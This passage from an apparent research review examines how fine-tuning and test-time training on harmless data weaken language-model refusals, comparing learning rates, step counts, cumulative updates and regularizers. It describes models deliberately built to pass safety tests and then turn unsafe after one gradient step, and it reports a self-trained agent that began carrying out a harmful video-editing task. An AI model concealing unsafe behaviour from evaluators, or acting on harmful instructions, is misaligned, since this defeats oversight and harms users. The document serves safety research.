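All these explanations concern models that developers trained in the usual way. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing only a model's responses before an update can't guarantee that the model will be safe afterwards, because two models can give identical responses and still react differently to the same gradient step.

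Two networks can give the same outputs but change by different amounts after the same training step. For example, suppose a very small network's output is a × b × input. One version has a = 1 and b = 1, and the other has a = 10 and b = 0.1, so both always give the same output. Each version then takes one gradient step to lower the output for an input of 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss equal to the output. The gradient for a is b, and the gradient for b is a. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99 and the output falls from 1 to 0.98. In the second, a hardly changes but b falls from 0.1 to 0, so the output falls to 0.

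The proof applies the same kind of rescaling to two layers of a larger network. Someone who chooses the scaling can make the network produce a particular forbidden response after one harmless gradient step. According to Bakman and colleagues, a layer with h hidden units can conceal up to h − 1 such responses.

The group then deliberately trained two language models to pass safety tests and become unsafe after an update. They compared these with the ordinary versions by taking one gradient step on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of responses to AdvBench requests that a judge rated safe:

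| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Specially built Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Specially built Mistral-7B | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The specially built models show that such a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. Their training explicitly rewarded unsafe behaviour after an update, which developers have no reason to do in ordinary training. Even then, the effect largely disappeared when the update used maths problems instead of general instructions. The authors don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models, and the two ordinary models in their experiment didn't collapse.

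The results for the ordinary models are more relevant to TTT because they were measured on unrelated harmful requests after a single step on harmless data, which provides much of the control missing from Antonelli's experiment. Llama's refusals hardly changed. Mistral's safe responses fell by 6.6 percentage points (about 33 of 500 requests) after the maths update, and by less than half a point after the same step on a different set of Alpaca examples. The group published no measure of how much the results vary across repeated updates. Their training examples included answers, so the experiment resembles TTT on solved examples more than TTT on a user's prompt.

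## How do step count and learning rate affect the damage?

A higher learning rate usually does more damage to refusals, but the effect of extra steps is much less clear. When Antonelli and colleagues trained models on the prompt, average harmful compliance was highest after one step and then declined, but they used higher learning rates for most of the shorter runs. When they kept the learning rate the same across step counts, extra steps made little difference on their main test.

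### How far each weight can move

In a plain gradient step, a weight with a large gradient moves a long way and a weight with a small gradient hardly moves. Most work on language models instead uses Adam, an optimizer that adjusts for the size of each weight's gradients:

change in weight = −η m / √v

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. On the first step, m is the gradient and √v is its size, so m/√v is 1 or −1. Every weight with a meaningful gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate η, whether its gradient is 0.1 or 0.0001.

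With Adam's default settings and a learning rate of η, no weight can move more than about 1.04η in any of the first ten steps. In a longer run, a weight whose gradient suddenly jumps can move several times η in one step, but most weights move less than η. A rough upper limit on how far a weight can move, or its "movement budget", is therefore η multiplied by the number of steps. If the learning rate changes during training, the budget is the sum of the rates at each step.

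One pass through about 50,000 Alpaca examples in batches of 128 takes about 390 steps. At the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ that Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, the budget is about 0.008. A 250-step TTRL run at 5 × 10⁻⁷ has a budget of about 0.0001, roughly sixty times smaller. Antonelli's runs with full fine-tuning ranged from 0.0000075 to 0.0002. The table compares some of these runs:

| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Budget | Harmful responses |
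|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B on Alpaca | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 390 | 0.0078 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Qwen3 8B on the harmful request | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.0002 | 0% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TTRL on maths | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 250 | 0.000125 | 22% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B on the harmful request | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.8% → 15.6% |
| Llama3 8B on the harmful request | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000075 | 0.4% → 0% |

The small TTRL budget could help explain why training on maths hardly affected refusals. But Qwen2.5 7B had a budget about 150 times smaller than Llama-2's, and its harmful responses rose by almost as much. The two rises aren't strictly comparable because the models, requests and judges differ, but the budget is still a poor predictor of damage across different kinds of training. It limits how far the weights move but not in which direction, and training on the harmful request itself may push them in a particularly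 harmful direction.

Moving each weight by only 0.00005 can noticeably change a unit's output if the movements are coordinated. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of 4,000 inputs, each of size 1, using weights of about 0.02 with random signs. Its output is typically about 1.3. If every weight moves by 0.00005 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 4,000 × 0.00005 = 0.2. Random movements of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.003. Training on a single prompt can produce coordinated movements, while a batch of varied examples is more likely to pull a weight in conflicting directions.

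### Where the budget misleads

The budget measures how far a weight moves only if the weight keeps moving in the same direction. If a weight's gradient has the same size and sign for five steps, the weight moves by 5η. If the sign alternates, Adam's averaging cancels much of the movement, and the weight ends up only about 1.4η from where it started. Two runs with equal budgets can therefore move the weights by very different amounts.

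The reported number of steps can also be lower than the number of updates. In reinforcement learning, one "step" often means collecting a batch of answers, which the system may then split into smaller batches, updating the model after each one. Khattar and colleagues used eight prompts per step. If each prompt had its own update, 250 steps would mean 2,000 updates and a budget of 0.001 instead of 0.000125, which is still only about one-eighth of the budget for Alpaca.

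LoRA complicates the calculation further, because the learning rate limits the movement of the small matrices B and A instead of the model's effective weights. In the version that Antonelli's group used, the model computes

W + (α/√r) BA

where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor that the researchers choose. B starts at zero, and A starts with small random values. If those values are typically about 0.01, each entry of W changes by roughly 0.01αη on the first step. With η = 2 × 10⁻⁴, this is about 0.00006 for α = 32 but 0.0005 for α = 256. The same learning rate can therefore produce updates that differ eightfold in size, and the group's one-step runs used values of α from 32 to 256.

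Effective movement also isn't directly comparable between LoRA and full fine-tuning. By this estimate, LoRA moved Qwen2.5 7B's weights about ten times as far in one step as full fine-tuning did, yet ASR@10 was almost the same. This is probably because full fine-tuning can move each weight in the direction that best fits the text, while LoRA has to move groups of weights together.

### Learning rate and batch size in ordinary fine-tuning

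The clearest comparison of learning rates comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on seven harmless tasks, including maths, medical questions, programming and translation. They used a learning rate of either 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate caused a substantially larger loss of safety in all three models and on most of the tasks.

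After training at the higher rate, the attack success rate (ASR) over the seven tasks averaged 20.2% for Llama, 19.1% for Qwen and 78.8% for Mistral. Mistral also became substantially less safe at the lower rate. Before training, its ASR on one of the three test sets was already 65.5%, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, so a rate that is safe for a well-protected model may not be safe for a less protected one.

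Qi's group found the same pattern with Alpaca in 2023. They raised the learning rate from the recommended 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and reduced the batch size from 128 to 64, 32 or 16. Higher rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses, which the group attributed to larger and less stable updates.

The number of updates could also explain the batch-size result. One pass through 50,000 examples takes about 390 updates in batches of 128 but 3,125 in batches of 16. At the higher learning rate, the run with the smallest batches has a movement budget of about 0.16, twenty times that of the standard run. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare batch sizes after the same number of updates.

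Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Harmfulness was highest with batches of 10 to 20 examples, so smaller batches didn't always do more damage, even though they meant more updates. But the group selected the training examples for their effect on safety, so 5 × 10⁻⁵ isn't a general threshold for harmless data.

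These results favour a low learning rate for TTT, but the numbers don't carry over directly, because a system that trains on one prompt effectively has a batch size of one. It can't average out the peculiarities of that prompt the way a batch of 128 varied examples can.

### Does damage really fade with more steps?

Antonelli's group tuned the learning rate separately for each of the smaller models and each number of steps, so it wasn't the same at every step count. The table shows ASR@10 on the AdvBench requests under full fine-tuning, with the learning rate in millionths in brackets:

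| Model | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 36% (50) | 16% (20) | 6% (10) | 6% (10) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 18% (50) | 10% (20) | 8% (20) | 4% (10) |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 18% (10) | 6% (5) | 8% (5) | 6% (3) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 6% (50) | 4% (30) | 2% (20) | 2% (20) |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% (7.5) | 24% (20) | 20% (10) | 22% (10) |

All five models complied most at the step count with the highest learning rate. For four of them this was one step, so the learning rate and the step count could explain the peak equally well. Llama3 8B helps separate the two explanations because its learning rate and ASR@10 were both highest at two steps.

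Each model also has one pair of neighbouring step counts with the same learning rate: two and five steps for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma, and five and ten for the other three models. From the lower step count to the higher, ASR@10 rose by 2 points (one request) in two of the five pairs, fell by 2 points in one and stayed the same in the other two. On JailbreakBench, the changes ranged from −2 to +5 points. So the damage didn't noticeably fade with more steps when the learning rate stayed the same.

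Two LoRA models also had the same settings at neighbouring step counts. ASR@10 rose from 6% to 8% for Gemma between one and two steps, and from 4% to 14% for Qwen2.5 7B between five and ten. The apparent decline after the first step or two is therefore probably due largely to lower learning rates. These pairs don't prove this, because almost all of them compare later steps at fairly low rates. None tests a second step on Qwen2.5 7B at the rate that did so much damage in the first.

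The size of each step may also matter more than the total budget. One step at a learning rate of 50 millionths left Qwen2.5 7B with an ASR@10 of 36%, while five steps at 10 millionths, which have the same total budget, left it at 6%. Adam uses a new gradient for each of the smaller steps, so some movements may cancel out. Several small steps might therefore be safer than a single large one, although Llama3 8B still reached 20% after five small steps.

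Smaller updates could also explain why the two largest models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B, seemed so resistant. The product of α, the learning rate and the number of steps is a rough measure of the size of a LoRA update. For Llama3 8B, ASR@10 was 0% when this product was 0.003, 2% at 0.010, and 22% at both 0.020 and 0.032. For the two largest models, the product never exceeded 0.008. The same settings were enough to break both models' refusals when an attacker chose the training text, but larger updates on the plain request might have weakened these models too.

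### Overfitting or recovered refusals?

Learning rates don't explain all of the results. On the Transluce requests for dangerous technical knowledge, Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 was 18.8% before training and 0% after ten steps of full fine-tuning. A smaller update should keep the score closer to its starting value rather than lower it. On the same requests, ASR@10 fell in four of the five pairs with unchanged learning rates, by up to 12.5 points.

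Overfitting is one possible explanation for the decline, since Antonelli's group counted broken responses as safe. Qi's group found that more passes through Alpaca in ordinary fine-tuning didn't necessarily make responses more harmful, probably because overfitting had also made the models worse at answering harmful requests. Vishnubhotla's group saw harmfulness rise and then fall within a single run, so the decline doesn't appear only when comparing runs with different learning rates.

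In a control experiment by Guan and colleagues, training on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples reduced Llama-2's general ability without weakening its refusals. Averaged over three runs, its harmfulness score on a five-point scale was 1.18 before training and 1.13 after, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.40 to 3.61.

The other possibility is that the models did start refusing again. Antonelli's results for harmless requests are some evidence against a general return to refusing, since Qwen3 8B refused 12.8% of them before training and 8.6% after ten steps of full fine-tuning. The model might still have become more likely to refuse harmful requests in particular. The judge also counted gibberish as a non-refusal, so this test can't rule out overfitting.

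The group already checked whether each response was a real answer, so the simplest next step would be to publish the shares of refusals, harmful answers and broken responses at each step count. If broken responses increase as harmful answers decline, overfitting probably caused the decline. If refusals increase instead, the models have recovered some of their safety behaviour.

A further experiment could separate the effects of learning rate and step count. Researchers would test every combination of, say, four learning rates and four step counts on the same model, with several random seeds and, if they use LoRA, a fixed α and rank. With fifty requests and ten responses to each, the 16 combinations would require 8,000 responses per model and seed, a modest amount of computation. At each fixed learning rate, ASR@10 should level off or keep rising with more steps if the lower rates caused the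 decline, and fall if the extra steps caused it.

The group kept the learning rate fixed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ on Tinker but published no figures for fewer than five steps, so we can't tell from those runs whether any damage appeared before step five and then disappeared.

### Can a safe learning rate still be useful?

A low learning rate can preserve both safety and the benefit of training, at least in TTRL on mathematics. In Khattar's maths-only runs, accuracy on the AMC problems rose in all five models, by 4.6 to 13.7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen improved from 24.0% to 37.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 6.5% to 14.0%. ASR hardly changed in most comparisons.

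However, those gains took hundreds of steps on a whole set of questions. A system that takes one step at the same rate would move each weight by at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the distance in Qwen2.5 7B's most damaging run with full fine-tuning. This would probably be safe, but it might not improve the answer. To match the TTRL budget in ten steps, the system would need a learning rate of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. When Llama3 8B trained on harmful requests for ten steps at a slightly lower rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, its ASR@10 rose from 2% to 22%, so a budget that is safe for maths questions isn't safe for every prompt.

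Training on augmented examples falls in between. With 250 training examples for a grid puzzle, one pass in batches of two would take 125 steps. Over those steps, a system could move the weights as far as it would in a single step with a much higher learning rate.

The comparison in *DataRx* suggests that safety and performance conflict. The higher learning rate weakened safety but generally produced better accuracy on the tasks the models had trained on. A developer who chose the rate by accuracy alone would often pick the more dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues tested only two rates, one ten times the other, so an intermediate rate might keep most of the accuracy gain with much less damage.

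I know of no comparable measurement for training on the prompt. Antonelli's group measured harm but didn't test whether the updates improved the models' answers, so some of the damaging learning rates may be higher than a useful system would need. To find out, researchers could take a task where training on the prompt should help, such as answering questions about a long document, and find the lowest rate that keeps most of the improvement. They could then measure refusals at that rate with the same number of steps.

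## Does damage build up when the updates are kept?

Damage can build up when a system keeps its updates, at least over hundreds of training steps. Several studies found that models became steadily less safe as they trained on harmless tasks and kept every change. There is less evidence on small test-time updates, but in the one experiment that kept them throughout a conversation, eleven updates on harmless text caused no consistent rise in harmful answers.

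### What a reset contains

Resetting the model keeps an update's side effects from carrying over to later queries. The system should delete the added LoRA matrices and also clear Adam's running averages, because leftover averages will push the next update partly in the direction of the last one.

Resetting the weights can't undo an answer the model has already given. Antonelli and colleagues restored the original weights after every request, and harmful compliance still rose, because each update affected the answer that came right after it. In a conversation, that answer also stays in the text the model reads, so it may influence later replies even after a reset.

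If the system keeps its updates for one conversation, harmless messages at the start could affect how the model treats a harmful request at the end, but other users are not affected. If it keeps them across a stream of tasks, such as a company's support queue, one customer's messages affect the answers that other customers get. If it keeps them permanently, the model answers every later query with all the earlier updates in place, and it may be hard to find which one caused the damage.

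Nobody appears to have published safety measurements for models built to update part of their weights as they process text, such as those using end-to-end or in-place test-time training.

### Drift that adds up and drift that cancels

Small updates could all push refusals the same way, or they could push in different directions and partly cancel. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, give an approximation that covers both cases. If φ<sub>t</sub> is the state of the LoRA weights after update t, and y is a possible answer to a later request, then after n updates:

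log P<sub>φₙ</sub>(y) − log P<sub>φ₀</sub>(y) ≈ Σ Δφ<sub>t</sub> · ∇log P<sub>φ₀</sub>(y)

Here Δφ<sub>t</sub> is the change that update t makes, so each update adds one positive or negative term.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of complying with a harmful request, and each update raises the log-odds of complying by 0.1. Eleven updates raise the log-odds by 1.1, which brings the chance of complying to about 5.8%. If each update is instead equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 0.1, the typical net change after eleven updates is 0.1 × √11, or about 0.33, in either direction. The chance of complying is then near 2.8% in some conversations and 1.4% in others.

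A short test could easily miss a small constant push. If every update adds 0.01 on top of the random 0.1, the constant part adds up to 0.11 after eleven updates, compared with about 0.33 for the random part. After 1,000 updates, the constant part adds up to 10 and the random part to about 3.2. The approximation would no longer hold by then, but the constant part would clearly be much larger.

Repeated runs can help distinguish drift that adds up from drift that cancels. The average across runs changes when drift adds up, but stays roughly where it was when drift cancels, even as the runs become increasingly different from one another.

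### Eleven updates in one conversation

Feng's group studied a chat system that answers each user message, then takes one LoRA step on that message and keeps the update until the conversation ends. The system does not train on its own replies. Because each update comes after the answer, any damage it does can appear only in later turns.

The paper is mainly about attacks. When an attacker chose the messages, the updates made all four models more likely to comply with a final harmful request, and the effect was largely specific to that request.

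The controls are more relevant here. The models had the same adversarial conversations, but the system trained on harmless text in place of the messages. This text never appeared in the conversation, so it could affect the answers only through the weights. One version used harmless messages on the same subject as the final request, and the other used general instructions from Alpaca. The table shows ASR@10 for 100 harmful requests:

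| Model | No updates | Harmless text, same subject | Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19% | 14% | 28% |
| Average | 43.8% | 43.5% | 43.5% |

The averages hardly differ. ASR@10 rose by 9 or 10 points in two of the eight comparisons but fell by as much as 11 points in others. The share of all responses that were harmful averaged 31.8% without updates, 28.8% after training on the same subject and 29.3% after training on Alpaca. The updates weren't especially small. Their total, measured roughly as α times the learning rate times the number of steps, was more than four times the largest that Antonelli's group used on Llama3 8B.

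This is the best available evidence that a few kept updates on harmless text do little damage. It also supports the idea that training on a harmful request weakens the answer to it, rather than just updating the weights. However, the adversarial conversations had already raised ASR@10 to nearly 70% for two of the models, which could hide a small effect. The group didn't test an ordinary conversation that ends with a plainly worded harmful request. Eleven updates are also too few to rule out a small, steady weakening with each update.

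The group did run 400 ordinary conversations through Qwen3 8B, using the first twelve messages of real chats from a public collection called WildChat. They checked these only with the alarm that Antonelli's group had designed, which measures whether a fixed set of harmful responses has become more probable. The alarm never went off when they compared the weights before and after the whole series of updates. When they checked each update separately, it went off at least once in 81% of conversations.

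The drift seems to cancel out, but the alarm can't confirm this because it can fail to go off even when harmful responses have become more probable. It also missed every successful attack on this model, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence about whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Models that write their own training tasks

Results from longer runs are less reassuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested six models before and after self-training, in which a model improves by practising on tasks that it or a companion system has generated. Safety declined in all six.

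Four of the models came from a method called Absolute-Zero. One model writes short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check each solution, and the model earns rewards both for correct solutions and for puzzles of a useful difficulty. No outside examples enter the training. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge rated safe, before and after training:

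| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 |

Some of these changes are small (4.5 points on HarmBench is 18 requests), but all twelve are in the same direction. The Coder models also received 160 requests for malicious software. The smaller model refused 31.3% of them before training and 0.6% afterwards, and the larger one refused 32.5% before and 5.0% afterwards. A poor attempt at writing the program didn't count as a refusal, so improved programming ability can't explain these drops.

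The main weakness of this evidence is that the starting models had less safety training to lose than a finished chat model. The two general Qwen models were base versions, without the chat training that teaches a model to refuse reliably, and all four models gave unsafe responses to about 30% or more of the HarmBench requests from the start.

Results from the other two models support the finding. A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model became less safe after training on planning tasks that a language model had generated. SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, completed 39.5% of a set of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. One task was to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, while the retrained one began to edit the video.

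The group ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety trended downwards in both models, and the group describes the damage as cumulative, with every step contributing. The overall trend fits accumulating drift, but the published curves are smoothed, and a general decline doesn't show that each step did damage.

Khattar's TTRL runs on mathematics were about as long, yet they hardly changed how often chat models complied with harmful requests. The difference may come from the chat models' stronger safety training or from the training tasks. Absolute-Zero's safety declined most on requests for malicious code, the kind of harm closest to its training puzzles.

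Some of the damage seems reversible. The smaller general model's HarmBench score started at 64.0%, fell to 59.5%, and rose to 62.75% after extra safety training. Shao's group considers this only a partial repair, though the remaining gap is five requests.

### Twenty rounds in isolation

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a closed system of two Qwen3 8B models for 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. One model wrote questions, the other learned to answer them, and the results helped train the question writer. Average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, or about 0.025 points per round. The attack success rate also rose overall, though it fluctuated noticeably between rounds. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the system picked the correct answer less and less often.

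These figures come from 50 harmful requests that an automated attack had altered, which is why harmfulness was already high at the start. They show that the system became easier to attack, but not whether it refused fewer unaltered requests. A second system also became less safe, even though it stored summaries of its experience in a memory instead of updating its weights. Its resistance to attack declined more slowly than the first system's, but its truthfulness fell faster.

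The paper also argues that such a decline is inevitable in any system that learns only from its own output. Its proof shows that the system can't gain information about human safety standards from one round to the next. But the amount of information could stay the same, so the proof alone doesn't imply a decline.

The rest of the argument concerns rare responses. If a type of response makes up a share p of the model's output, the chance that it is entirely absent from N training samples is

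(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If one response in 1,000 is a refusal and the system trains on 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that the samples include no refusals. Nothing in the loss then directly maintains refusals. The paper assumes that responses missing from the samples tend to become less likely. That is plausible, but it is the point in dispute, and Khattar's results count against it as a general rule. In that work, the models trained on maths problems, which gave them no practice at refusing, and their refusals mostly persisted.

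The theory also covers only isolated systems. A chat service that trains on its users' messages receives new text all the time, which could slow the drift or speed it up.

### One harmless subject after another

Fine-tuning on a sequence of subjects gives the clearest picture of cumulative drift, although the measurement has a serious problem. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, carrying each change into the next stage. The model's safety score started at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9.

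The average score fell sharply, while the standard deviation across five runs stayed close to 2 points. If the changes had cancelled out, the average would have stayed stable and the runs would have spread apart around it. The order of the first three subjects made little difference to the score, which was between 40.5 and 44.9 after all three for every possible order.

The safety score, however, averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias. Losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33.3 points, but it fell by 66.5, so truthfulness and bias must account for at least 33.2 points, about half of the decline. This is surprising because the model's general knowledge score fell by only 1.3 points over the first three subjects. The result needs to be replicated with refusals reported separately.

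Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, suggest why kept updates might be harmless for a while and then suddenly weaken refusals. Earlier work, which they build on, found that a safe model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weights where refusals hold, and that refusals collapse abruptly outside it. A model might stay in the basin through many small steps but could leave it in one large step.

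Repeated small updates can carry a model out of its safety basin, the region of weights in which it stays safe, if they keep moving it towards the edge. The basin can also shrink. Bach's group trained two chat models on 3,000 randomly chosen Dolly examples, then measured how well safety held up when they shifted the weights in random directions. The safety margin fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 67.7 to 52.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The attack success rate (ASR) rose only moderately, from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama. A model that still refuses most harmful requests may therefore be easier for the next update to make unsafe, and testing only its responses would not reveal this.

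### From long runs to small updates

Most of these runs differ greatly from a series of small test-time updates. The *SafeAnchor* experiment took about 940 gradient steps per subject, at four times the learning rate used in the conversational study. A service that took one step per message would need nearly 5,000 messages to match the number of steps across all five subjects. A single conversation will rarely come close to that number, but a busy service that never resets could reach it within hours.

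The text would also differ from fine-tuning data. A fine-tuning run repeats thousands of examples of one task, with answers to imitate, so many of its gradients can point in the same direction. Gradients from different users' messages on unrelated subjects are more likely to cancel out. A stream of similar tasks, such as programming problems from one company, would be closer to a long fine-tuning run, especially if the model also trained on its own solutions.

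Researchers could test this directly by keeping the updates from ordinary user messages and measuring responses to plainly worded harmful requests after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. They would repeat the experiment with different messages, and restore the pre-test checkpoint after each test to avoid training on the harmful requests. A rising average ASR would mean that the drift adds up. If the average held steady while the ASRs of individual runs spread further apart, most of the drift would be cancelling out across runs, though some copies of the model could still end up much less safe than others.

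## Can a regularizer preserve refusals during the update?

A regularizer can preserve most of a model's refusals during ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, often with only a small loss of task performance. No published experiment appears to have tested one under test-time training (TTT). The fine-tuning results may not apply to TTT, because most regularizers have no effect on the first gradient step and a TTT system may take only one step.

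A regularizer is a term or constraint that penalises unwanted change during training. In the usual form, the system lowers

L<sub>task</sub>(θ) + λR(θ)

where R measures the unwanted change and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is too small, refusals can still weaken. If it is too large, the model hardly learns. The main options differ in what they try to keep the same:

| What it protects | Formula | Safety data needed | Extra work per query |
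|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² | None | Almost none |
| Important weights | (λ/2) Σ F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ₀<sub>i</sub>)² | Safety examples, once | Almost none |
| Outputs on safety prompts | λ × average KL(p₀ ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>) | A fixed set of prompts | Processing the prompts at every step |
| Safety loss, by projection | g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s | Prompts with safe responses | Processing the examples at every step |
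| Refusal-related directions | λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖² | Examples to find the directions, once | Little |

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and p₀ for the original model's output probabilities. F<sub>i</sub> is the importance of weight i, g is the task gradient and s is the safety gradient. The vectors h and h̃ represent an internal state of the model before and after the update, and P picks out the part of a change that lies along refusal-related directions.

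### Keeping the weights close

The simplest penalty pulls each weight back towards its original value, more strongly the further it has moved. If the task gradient stays constant, the penalty shortens the movement without changing its direction. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, the weights move 65% as far in ten steps as they would without the penalty. A lower learning rate would have much the same effect.

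Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to some weights more than others. It estimates each weight's importance from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe responses are to that weight alone. Suppose one weight has an importance of 5 and a task gradient of 1, and another has an importance of 0 and a task gradient of 2. After ten of the same steps, the first weight has moved by 0.2, compared with 1 without the penalty. The second has moved by the full 2, so the model can still learn the task by changing that weight.

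Treating each weight separately is also EWC's weakness. Suppose the safety loss is 2(x + y)² and both weights start at zero. Raising both by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the loss, but raising x and lowering y by 0.1 adds nothing. EWC gives the two weights equal importance, so it penalises both changes equally. If refusals depend on a few directions that each combine many weights, EWC may block a lot of harmless learning and still allow some changes that weaken refusals.

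### Keeping the outputs close

A KL penalty lets the weights change as long as the model's responses to a fixed set of safety prompts stay similar to the original model's. The original model's probabilities for those prompts never change, so an operator can compute them once and store them.

Springer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to measure KL divergence specifically on safety prompts. If the original model behaves exactly as its developer intended, the update raises its safety loss by the average KL divergence on those prompts. But real models sometimes comply with harmful requests even before the update, and a KL penalty would preserve those failures too.

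The penalty can also stay small when behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a model refuses a request 98% of the time and complies otherwise. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 90%, the KL divergence is only 0.05, but the chance that at least one of ten independent responses is harmful rises from 18% to 65%.

The choice of reference model matters when a system keeps its updates. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo and colleagues combined gradient projection with a penalty for diverging from the model as it was before training on the current subject. Such a penalty can stay small at every stage while the model drifts far from the original. Measuring divergence from the original model instead would avoid this. They also found that reversing the order of the two models in the KL formula lowered safety by 1.8 points.

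Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the penalty according to how risky the training data looks. Their loss is

(1 − β)L<sub>task</sub> + βL<sub>KL</sub>, where β = 0.1 + 0.8r

The risk score r runs from 0 to 1 and comes from either a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state or a second language model that scores the responses. Unlike *SafeAnchor*, this method measures KL divergence on the training examples.

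The design mainly targets harmful training data. On harmless text r should be near 0, so the penalty is weakest in exactly the case where nobody intends harm. The group also fine-tuned five chat models on GSM8K's school maths problems, and the table shows ASR on 300 harmful requests alongside accuracy on maths:

| Model | ASR before | ASR, ordinary | ASR, adaptive | Maths before | Maths, ordinary | Maths, adaptive |
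|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The penalty protected both Llama models well. It prevented only about a third of the damage to Phi and made little difference to the Qwen models, with the smaller Qwen improving by just two requests.

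Varying the penalty's strength doesn't seem to have added much on this harmless data. The group also tried Qi and colleagues' constraint on a response's first few tokens, which doesn't adapt to risk. For three of the five models, the two methods differed by at most three requests out of 300.

Goel and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fundamental, because their method improved both compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But training on maths made four of the five models worse at maths. When training does harm, a penalty that keeps a model near its original weights will seem to have no downside. For three of the models, not training at all would have been both safer and more accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence about a TTT system whose updates improve its answers.

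### Projecting the task gradient

Gradient projection changes the direction of the update. Before each step, the system computes the safety gradient s on some stored examples. If g·s is negative, the planned step would weaken refusals, and the system removes the conflicting part:

g' = g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s

The earlier example of how one step affects the safety loss used g = (1, 2), s = (1, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1. The step raised the safety loss by 0.2, half from direct overlap and half from curvature. Here g·s = −1 and ‖s‖² = 2, so projection changes the gradient to (1.5, 1.5). Its dot product with s is zero, so direct overlap no longer raises the safety loss. With the same curvature of 4, the safety loss still rises by 0.005 × 4 × (1.5² + 1.5²) = 0.09.

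This is a good trade, because the first-order improvement on the task falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. But projection is sure to keep the loss on stored safety examples from increasing only if the steps are small enough for curvature not to matter, although Alssum and colleagues describe it as formally ensuring this.

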